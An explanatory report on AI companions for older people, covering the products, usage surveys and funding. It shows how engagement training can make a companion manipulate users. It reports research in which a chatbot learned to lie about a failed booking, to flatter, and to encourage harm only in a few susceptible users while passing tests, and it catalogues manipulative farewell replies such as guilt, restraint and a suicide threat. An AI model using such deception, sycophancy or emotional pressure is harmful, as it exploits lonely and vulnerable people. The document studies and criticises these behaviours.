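# Dignity, manipulation and deception in AI companions for older people

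## What are AI companions for older people, and who uses and pays for them?

An AI companion is a robot, app or chatbot that someone uses at least partly for company. The products range from furry robots that purr when stroked to programs that hold long conversations, store what users tell them and bring it up later. Companies market several to older people and their families, and public agencies in the United States have given some away since 2018, hoping to ease loneliness.

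Many users say they like their AI companions. Critics raise three objections. The first is manipulation, because a company that profits from use has reason to build a companion that exploits people's loneliness to keep them talking. The second is deception, because a machine that says it loves or misses its user invites that person to believe something false. The third is that giving a lonely person a machine injures their dignity by withholding the attention and respect that other people owe them.

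### Kinds of product

Robot animals are the simplest companions and do not converse. Paro, a Japanese robot in the shape of a baby seal, has sensors under its white fur and moves and cries when someone strokes it. Care homes use it mainly with residents who have dementia. Joy for All cats and dogs, from the American company Ageless Innovation, work on the same principle and cost less. New York's Office for the Aging has handed out Ageless Innovation's pets since 2018, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (Banse, 2023) reports that agencies in Washington State gave more than 700 robot puppies and kittens to lonely older adults and people with dementia over about two years.

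ElliQ is a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, on general sale since 2022. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command, ElliQ lights up and speaks when its user enters the room. It may suggest a stretching exercise or a call to a relative, or remind the user to take a pill. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes one long-standing user, Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York. The robot asks him each morning how he slept, shows him pictures of the Grand Canyon and connects him to bingo games with hundreds of other older players. He told the reporter that "it's like you have somebody living with you." He sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

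Companion apps offer a similar relationship on a phone. Replika gives each user a single lasting partner with a name and a face, while Character.AI offers a large cast of characters, many written by other users. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* distinguishes such apps, built for role-play and emotional continuity, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were not designed as companions.

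People also use general chatbots as companions, often without meaning to. Alex Suarez, a 74-year-old retired psychologist profiled by Newsday, distrusted AI until she heard an owl one night and asked a chatbot whether the birds might be mating. She now discusses books and art with chatbots and records her dreams with them. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the usual path, and that emotional support tends to grow out of practical tasks, much as friendship grows out of shared work. Regulation that covers only products labelled as companions may therefore miss the one most used for companionship. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 83% of Americans of all ages who use AI for social or emotional purposes had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while only 8% had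 used Character.AI.

### How a chatbot produces a companion's replies

The conversational products rest on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers train it further to produce helpful or friendly replies. To turn it into a companion, a company adds a persona, which is a written description of a character with details such as a name, a manner of speaking and perhaps a history, and a memory, which is usually a separate store of notes about the user. When the user sends a message, the software combines the persona, the notes that seem relevant, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text, and the model continues that text with a reply, a fragment at a time. If a note records that the user has a cat named Una, the reply may include a question about Una. A proactive prompt works the same way, except that a clock or a sensor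 starts the process instead of a message. A company can therefore adjust how warm the companion seems by changing, among other things, the persona's wording, what the memory keeps and which replies the training favours.

### How many older people use them

Few older Americans use chatbots for company, though the count depends heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that in February 2026, 1% of US adults aged 65 and over said they use chatbots for companionship and 2% said they use them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the figures were 7% and 20%. Much of the gap exists because older people are less likely to use chatbots at all. Pew's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* reports that 23% of people 65 and over ever use one, compared with 49% of all adults.

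Elon University's survey, three months later, gave a much higher figure. It classed 14% of internet users aged 65 and over, and 17% of those aged 50 to 64, as "AI companion users". But the category included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Across all ages, 66% of these companion users had sought entertainment, while 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely. If the same share applies to older users, which cannot be confirmed from the published figures, about 3% of older internet users turn to a chatbot when lonely. That is close to Pew's result and a better guide than 14% to how many use AI for company in the ordinary sense.

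The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging found in February 2025 that 12% of people aged 50 and over had used AI for social connection, but the question included voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Interest is higher than use, especially among lonely people. AARP (2025), the American organisation for people over 50, found that 15% of adults aged 45 and over were interested in AI for companionship and conversation, rising to 23% among those who were lonely. Neither survey counted robot animals, such as the mechanical cats some nursing home residents have.

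### Loneliness, isolation and vulnerability

Loneliness is the painful feeling of having less or poorer company than one wants, while social isolation means having few relationships or contacts, whether or not one minds. A person can experience either without the other. A widow whose children visit every Sunday, for example, may still be lonely for her husband. The distinction matters when judging an AI companion because it could make someone less lonely while their human contact stays the same or falls. A robot that places video calls to the user's daughter might also reduce isolation.

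Neither condition is particular to old age. AARP found that 35% of people aged 60 and over were lonely, compared with 46% of those aged 45 to 59, and older respondents have been less lonely in its surveys since the first one in 2010. Experience Life reports the same pattern in a University of Michigan poll, where people aged 50 to 64 were more likely to be lonely than older respondents.

Vulnerability, a raised chance of being harmed or exploited, comes from impairment, dependence, grief or isolation. Age predicts it poorly, as two ElliQ users show. Niemiec, at 88, mows his own lawn, trims his own trees and silences the robot when it bores him. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss of Maryland, a 63-year-old widow with chronic pain and early-onset Alzheimer's disease who takes ten medications. A rule based on age would protect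 him before her. She may also have more to gain, since she exercises more, remembers her medicines and has met new people since the robot arrived.

Public agencies that give AI companions to isolated or ill older people deliberately reach a group far more vulnerable than most people of the same age. An official told Fortune (2023) that the average client of New York's Office for the Aging is an 83-year-old woman on a low income with four to ten chronic conditions.

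### Who chooses, who pays and who uses

An older person can buy ElliQ for their own use, as people often do with ordinary consumer products. Quiroz-Gutierrez says it costs from $40 a month plus an initial $250, or at least $730 in the first year; AARP's article puts the subscription at $60. These prices are high for this market. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) found that most adults aged 50 and over would use AI only if it were free or covered by insurance, even for the tasks where they saw most value in it. Generally fewer than one in five would pay for it themselves.

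Public agencies in New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Washington and Maryland have paid for ElliQ and supplied it to users free of charge. New York's programme, run with the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, had placed roughly 750 of about 900 robots by March 2026, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which relied on the Associated Press. Often a professional first suggests the device. Newsday describes a Suffolk County caseworker who turned to ElliQ for a 90-year-old client who lived alone and whose family was out of state. Intuition Robotics' chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Audacy that case managers had been "integral" in explaining the device, supporting its installation and introducing the company to clients.

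In March 2026 Washington became the first state to allow reimbursement for the companion robot ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports that the state set no cap on the number of eligible people. Washington's involvement began in 2023, when a local agency used leftover COVID relief money and small foundation grants to pay for robots for 20 rural residents. One of them, Jan Worrell, then 83, called ElliQ her roommate. With the robot and a medical alert watch, she felt confident enough to cancel her deposit on a place in assisted living. Her son was impressed too, but worried about how much data the device collected on her sleep and movements.

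A recipient must have a case manager and live at home or be moving to one. According to ElliQ's *Check your eligibility now*, the state pays the whole cost, and the user leases the robot and can have it collected free if it does not suit them. Community First Choice, one of the two programmes that supply it, serves adults who would otherwise need the level of care of a hospital, nursing home or similar institution.

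On paper, Washington State is buying assistive technology rather than company. Washington State DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), the programme manual in force shortly before the ElliQ decision, let case managers authorise assistive technology only for a documented need. It excluded monthly subscriptions and anything solely recreational, and limited spending to $550 a year without an approved exception. ElliQ's page for case managers accordingly presents the robot as an "Assistive Technology device" that supports daily tasks and health. Intuition Robotics' brochure for case managers, *Helping your clients stay healthy at home with ElliQ* (2026), tells them to identify eligible clients, fill out a form and request an exception to the rules. It also includes a testimonial in which a New York user says of the robot, "I just love her," and reports that it made her less lonely.

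The case manager therefore chooses the device, Medicaid pays for it and the client uses it. The manual requires the case manager to get the client's consent before ordering equipment, and any client can send the robot back. But agreeing to a device that a trusted official recommends is a weaker kind of choice than looking for one, especially for a person who depends on that official for other care.

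### What each source of income rewards

A company that relies on subscriptions earns the same from a user who talks for five minutes a day as from one who talks for five hours, and the second costs more in computing. The company needs customers not to cancel, so heavy use matters to it as a sign that they will renew, and the moment when a user tries to leave matters most. It loses revenue when a user cancels, even if the user has found better companionship elsewhere.

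Companies that fund an app through advertising benefit more directly from the time people spend on it. Each further conversation is another chance to show an advertisement, and what users confide can help to choose which one. Older people who will not pay for AI are the natural audience for such an app. Shi and colleagues argue that companies in this field already have strong incentives to increase time spent, messages sent and return visits. In Elon's survey, 27% of companion users, of all ages, felt that their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, though this impression cannot show what any company intended.

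Under a public contract, the supplier has to satisfy the agency on whatever the agency chooses to measure. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that to win over insurers and health plans, the company had to shift its pitch from how ElliQ helps older adults to how it helps the payer, "measured in ROI", or return on investment. The two benefits can coincide, since an extra year at home saves the state money and is what Worrell wanted. But a companion can also benefit the payer without making the older person any happier, because someone who is safe, takes their medication and is miserable costs a health plan little.

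Public money doesn't remove suppliers' interest in engagement either, because they offer usage as proof of value. New York's Office for the Aging credited its pilot with a 95% reduction in loneliness, and on its website it praised ElliQ's follow-up conversations because they "create a sense of relationship with the AI", as The Altamont Enterprise reported. Intuition Robotics advertises more than 45 interactions a day to Washington's case managers, and Fierce Healthcare reports an average of 60 a day for the state's pilot. If officials treat those numbers as evidence of benefit, the company has a reason to raise them.

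## How does training a companion for engagement lead it to manipulate?

A company that wants people to use its companion more can add bingo games or speed up slow replies. It can also choose what the companion says based on measured use. Engagement optimisation, which means training or adjusting a product to increase minutes, messages or return visits, can lead to manipulation even if nobody at the company wants that. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, and the optimisation process favours whatever wording raises the number, regardless of why it works.

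### How a metric comes to choose words

Revenue arrives too slowly to guide daily decisions, so managers track faster measures, such as how many people open the app each day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

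The company can then use the metric in an A/B test, giving two versions of the companion to two randomly chosen groups of users and keeping the version that scores better. Reinforcement learning builds the metric into the training itself. Developers usually start with a reward model, a second program that learns from past conversations to predict a signal, such as whether the user will write back. The companion generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This process covers vastly more replies than an A/B test, which compares only a few finished versions, so it may make wording more likely that no employee has read.

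Suppose a user says goodnight, and the companion sometimes answers "Sleep well" and sometimes "I'll be lonely until you're back." If the second answer brings more messages, it earns a higher score, even if nobody wrote or approved that line, and whether the user stayed out of pleasure or guilt.

### What happened when companies trained on real users

An early test took place on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) automatically labelled millions of old replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and unengaging if the user left. A reward model learned to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers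 left the chatbot itself unchanged and described the method as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

Conversations grew by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. In a separate thirty-day test on new users, the researchers compared three reward models, with these results:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
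| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These effects are large for a crude method and a chatbot that is primitive by present standards. But Irvine and colleagues measured only how long people talked and whether they came back, not why. The gains could have come from better stories or from emotional pressure.

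In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta later trained the model itself on a signal from real users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply they like, and people who did so on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The researchers rewarded the model for earning hearts as well as for being helpful and safe. The version rewarded most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

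Training on users' hearts also had an unintended effect. People often put a heart on a friendly farewell, so the model began to say goodbye more often, sometimes when the user had only just said hello. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on signals of affection can therefore make a companion cut conversations short instead of clinging to users. The effect depends on what happened to precede the signal in the data, and developers may find that out only afterwards.

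### How a model learns to single out a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when some users approve of replies that harm them. A language model played the users, in place of real people, and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small chatbot on these ratings. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting.

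The chatbot changed within a few rounds of training. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and users reacted badly when told. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-like experiment with a group in which only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement and the other 98% preferred sound advice. Background information at the start of each conversation implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. After training, the chatbot encouraged the 2% in harmful behaviour and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The result held even when the background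 did not describe the 2% as gullible.

Training adjusts how likely each reply is, given all the text that comes before it. If encouragement gets approval after one kind of background and disapproval after another, a model scores highest by encouraging only after the first kind. It can learn to do this without a separate step in which it decides who is weak. The same process teaches a companion to talk about gardening with gardeners.

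Targeted harm is also hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour. A filter that removed harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead began to suggest that the user might not want to travel.

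The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any commercial companion targets users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users approve of harm. When they trained on longer exchanges of up to ten steps, which are closer to companionship, the training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm compared with exchanges of one or two steps.

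Later work has supported parts of the result. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences and found that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Han and colleagues confirmed that models also exploit feedback from real people, but did not report whether more vulnerable users received different replies, so the evidence that models target these users comes mainly from simulation.

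### Why the average rewards targeting: an invented example

A hypothetical companion app has 100 users. When someone says goodnight, the companion can give a guilt-inducing reply, such as saying that it will sit alone in the dark until morning. This mildly annoys 98 users, who each send 0.1 fewer messages a day. The other two feel responsible for the companion and each send 10 more messages a day.

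If the companion uses the reply on everyone, the average change per user is:

(2 × 10 − 98 × 0.1) ÷ 100 = +0.102 messages a day

If it uses the reply only on the two, the change is:

(2 × 10) ÷ 100 = +0.2 messages a day

An A/B test of the first policy would show an improvement, even though almost every user liked the companion less. The second policy nearly doubles the gain without annoying any user who might complain. Training that rewards messages will therefore tend to push a model that can tell users apart towards the second policy.

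If only one user in 200 is susceptible, using the reply on everyone would lower the average by about 0.05 messages, and it would fail an A/B test. Using it only on susceptible users would still raise the average by 0.05. The other users' annoyance therefore prevents the reply from being used on susceptible people only if the companion treats everyone alike.

The companion doesn't need to identify its targets accurately either. If some cue picks out 20 of the 100 users, including the two susceptible ones, those two add 20 messages in total, the other 18 subtract 1.8, and the average across all 100 users rises by 0.182. That is 91% of the gain from targeting only the two, even though the cue is wrong about nine in ten of the users it picks.

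### Which signals could pick out an older user

A conversational companion receives many such cues. A bereaved user may say that her husband has died, and the companion may store that fact. She may also write late at night or on an anniversary. A confused user may ask the same question twice in ten minutes, lose the thread of a story or get the day wrong. An isolated user may mention no visitors, talk for hours on public holidays and reply immediately whenever the companion prompts her. A robot that can sense whether someone is in the room could also detect how rarely its user goes out.

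None of these signs proves that a person is easy to manipulate, since many widows are shrewd and some people who live alone like it. But by the arithmetic, a loose statistical link is enough. It is an inference that training would lead a companion to exploit grief or confusion, because the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation were gullible or dependent, not bereaved or cognitively impaired.

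Some evidence suggests that chatbots already answer people differently depending on their state of mind. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users who scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Replika gave more advice to users with a strong bond to it. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Answering people differently can be considerate, as when a friend changes how they speak to someone who is grieving. The transcripts also don't show what a company rewarded in training, and Chu and colleagues note that platforms rarely disclose this.

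### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, arises in the same way and is much better documented. Developers commonly train models on people's judgments of which replies are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the language model agree more often.

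*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-scoring replies that the model could already give. Suppose 20% of a model's replies to mistaken users agree with them. Training for high scores will increase agreement if agreeing replies make up 40% of the highest-scoring replies, and reduce it if they make up only 10%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models fail, likewise cautions that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on bias in the human comparisons of replies. RLHF can therefore make a model more willing to correct people if those judging its replies reward correction.

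On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Companions depend on memory, and in some cases the chatbot's memory of its user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

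Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in A/B tests, people preferred the update's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update felt wrong, and one member said it was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when managers released the update on the basis of the A/B results. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

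The developer of a product with hundreds of millions of users used their approval as a reward and their return visits to help choose the version, which produced a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. Sycophancy is not always manipulation, but a companion that agrees with a lonely man that his daughter has abandoned him may keep him talking while damaging his relationship with her. Agreeing may be even more dangerous when a person with dementia voices a delusion.

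Newer evidence suggests that tests on single messages miss part of the problem. Chu and colleagues also examined weekly conversations between 110 people and GPT-4.1 over four weeks. When users were distressed, the chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. When the distress came from within rather than from an outside event, it also set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often, and challenged what they said less often. Some of those referrals may have been wise, so the change is not simply growing flattery. It does show that a companion's behavior in the first week is a poor guide to how it will behave by the fourth.

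### Would manipulated users leave?

A serious counterargument from companies is that people tend to cancel subscriptions to products that make them feel worse, so training for long-term retention should penalize manipulation. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes this case. It says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that it tracks return visits because they show that the product is useful.

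The Chai experiment gives this argument some support. The reward model that predicted whether users would write back produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The model that avoided replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was twice as large. A company that looked only at length would have chosen the model that improved retention least. The GPT-4o episode also ended quickly because users objected.

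The argument holds when people can recognise manipulation, have a better alternative and leave while the company is still measuring. An isolated person has fewer alternatives, and someone with a failing memory may not connect their unease with a conversation from last week. A user who returns out of guilt counts as retained, so manipulation through guilt raises retention instead of lowering it. When a public agency pays, a dissatisfied user gets no monthly bill to prompt them to think about cancelling. Losing a small group also hardly affects the total. In the invented example, if both susceptible users eventually left in distress, retention would fall by only two percentage points, which an unrelated improvement could easily hide.

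Retention is also awkward to train on. Irvine and colleagues point out that measuring thirty-day retention requires keeping the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days. Han and colleagues warn that reward models can struggle to predict such long-term signals. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on quick substitutes such as hearts and replies, even when they care about the long run.

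OpenAI's later experience shows that retention can conflict with safety. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to experts whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite, safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

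### Is there evidence of such training in products for older people?

No public evidence shows that Intuition Robotics trains ElliQ to maximise use, but the company does use some of the same methods. *Intuition Robotics raises $36M for cognitive agents for seniors, smart vehicles* (Demaitre, 2020) reported that the robot's software combined reinforcement learning with rules written by human experts, and that the company wanted to run A/B tests with users. Its chief executive, Dor Skuler, said the software weighs "the probability of success" of different plans, but he did not say what counts as success. The training rewards useful encouragement if success means that a user takes the walk she had set as a goal, but it rewards engagement if success means only that she answers.

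Skuler gave more detail five years later in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (Wessling, 2025), which reported that ElliQ calculates a confidence score to decide whether to speak, show something on its screen or only turn on a light, and that its interruptions serve goals the user has set. About 60% of interactions begin with the robot, so the company could raise the daily interaction counts it advertises by making ElliQ speak up more often.

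The company's code of ethics commits it to limiting how many times a day the robot approaches its user. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a rejection of metrics that put talking to an AI above talking to people. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Skuler, work for Intuition Robotics. A code of ethics also cannot show what the software is rewarded for. Still, the limit is a real constraint if the company enforces it, and a company interested only in how much people use the robot would have little reason to adopt one.

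The evidence is more direct for older people who talk to ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged that it used users' approval as a reward, and says it tracks how often they return.

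## What do companion apps do when a user tries to leave?

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would on the phone, which signals to the app that they are leaving. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp published a study of how companion apps respond. They found that popular apps often answer a goodbye with guilt, pressure or a teasing hint of something more, and that such answers keep people in the conversation. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), that the tactics were far more common than anyone on the team had expected.

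The researchers found that nearly a quarter of the users of three companion apps said goodbye before leaving, and that they were more likely to do so after a long conversation. Most users just stop typing, so they never receive a manipulative reply to a farewell. The users most likely to receive one are those who talk longest.

A goodbye is doubtful evidence that a user has grown attached, because some people are probably just being polite. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long experiment, varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users and counted their goodbyes as a measure of attachment. People also said goodbye unusually often to the versions that most avoided a relationship, and the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI was not significant.

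### The audit of six apps

The Harvard team then tested how six apps reply to farewells, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then sending a stock farewell, such as a remark about logging off. The team saved the companion's next reply and started a new account or conversation so that nothing carried over. Two researchers sorted the replies by hand and agreed almost every time.

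| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for five apps. It excludes a sixth, Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast because they expected it to behave well. With Flourish, the average is 31%.

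The manipulative replies fell into six types, and a few replies combined more than one:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook, which the researchers call fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
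| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

It is debatable whether all of these replies are manipulative. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" and mean it kindly. The study's setup may also have encouraged that reply, because the researchers told GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions and then had it break off abruptly after four exchanges. Without the replies that were counted only because they remarked on an early exit, the rate across the five apps falls from 37% to about a quarter, which is still high for such short conversations.

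The audit did not establish whether the tactics came from training, from the companies' instructions to the model or from a side effect of adjusting it. Training for engagement could produce them, but so could the fiction and role-play in a model's training text. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character that is popular for its jealousy will act jealous. A user who picked that character may see a grabbed wrist as part of the story, but someone who came for ordinary company is less likely to.

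### What a manipulative goodbye does to people

To find out whether the tactics work, the team ran an experiment in May 2025 with 1,161 American adults, paid $3 each. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then had to send one of three farewells and randomly received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. The researchers did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation with a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

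All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Curiosity hook | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 |

The researchers summarised this as up to a fourteenfold rise in engagement. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the curiosity hook gained Jessie about 80 seconds and three or four very short messages. The harm to one person on one evening is small, but a companion can repeat it every night.

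Averages also hide differences between people. The time participants spent after the emotional neglect reply varied widely, with a standard deviation of 91 seconds, more than twice the average. This suggests that many participants left almost at once and a minority stayed much longer. The researchers did not examine who was in that minority, which is what one would most want to know about a product for lonely people.

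Participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty or entertained they felt on reading the reply, and the team tested which of these feelings could statistically explain the extra engagement. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the curiosity hook. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, which would fit people sending a quick protest and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement. The researchers had partly expected the result for guilt, because people seldom feel guilty towards someone they have known for only 15 minutes.

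This kind of analysis provides weaker evidence than the experiment it is part of, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not people's feelings, which were reported only after the conversation. The finding about enjoyment is stronger than the rest because a later experiment supports it.

The team read 250 of the conversations in which a participant had sent at least one more message, 50 for each tactic. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go. About 43% replied politely, 31% carried on out of curiosity and 15% objected, some of them by calling the chatbot creepy. Polite replies were most common after the premature exit and emotional neglect messages, where more than half of participants gave one. One participant responded to the restraint message by offering to come back after eight that evening.

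Much of the engagement measured in the experiment therefore came from people trying to leave. A company that measures engagement by counting messages cannot distinguish a user who writes "I really must go now" from one who wants to keep talking.

In June 2025 the team repeated the test with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US adult population, using only the neutral goodbye and the curiosity hook. Half of the participants chatted for five minutes beforehand and half for fifteen, and the hook worked equally well in both groups. It kept people in the chat longer and raised their curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but their enjoyment stayed at about 57. The results show that the hook needs almost no relationship to work. They don't show how well the other tactics work after months of daily conversation, which is how people use a companion.

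### Do the tactics cost the company its users?

The companies argue that manipulated users will cancel (see Section 2). The Harvard team tested a version of this argument on 1,137 people. Each read one exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. They also rated whether they would warn others and whether the company deserved to be sued.

The crude tactics made people more inclined to quit. The average rating for quitting was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. After the curiosity hook, the tactic that held people longest, it was 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral goodbye. The hook had no measurable negative effect on the other questions either. These were stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they give a company little reason to expect that a polite hook will hurt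 its business.

In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast report, De Freitas said people are "not very good at detecting" this tactic and suggested that regulators might define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. But in his team's own data, people who read the fictional exchange rated the curiosity hook as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, although they didn't seem to mind it. People may be able to spot the hook when a researcher asks them about it but miss it in the middle of a conversation.

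Noticing manipulation does seem to help people resist it. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk on the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate, a result that was not in the 2025 paper. He called this a cognitive defence. It depends on suspicion and on understanding what the other party is trying to do, and dementia can weaken both.

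### Have other researchers found the same thing?

No independent team appears to have repeated the audit or the experiments. The rates for each app are from 2025 and may no longer hold, because the apps have had well over a year to change.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides the closest corroboration, drawing on interviews with 16 people aged 18 to 26 about romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared extracts from their chats in a diary study, so this evidence comes from real users rather than users simulated by a language model. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said that its farewell made her "second-guess everything." Another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill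 figure in a novel. The threat still frightened the woman, and she has been afraid to try another such relationship.

Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen people, too few to show how common any of this is. They recruited partly by approaching people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, and such people may have had more dramatic experiences than most. The interviews do add evidence of what happens over time. Some of these relationships had lasted more than a year, and the pressure continued well after users said goodbye, with companions sending messages to ask where they were.

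Longer records provide similar but less direct evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from a group that included some very heavy users. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. The direction of cause is unclear, because users who already intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to turn the conversation romantic.

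One randomised trial suggests that most people who try a companion can stop using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had carried on after the study ended, compared with 62% of the word-game group. However, the trial did not test manipulative farewells, and a group average would not reveal a few users who could not stop.

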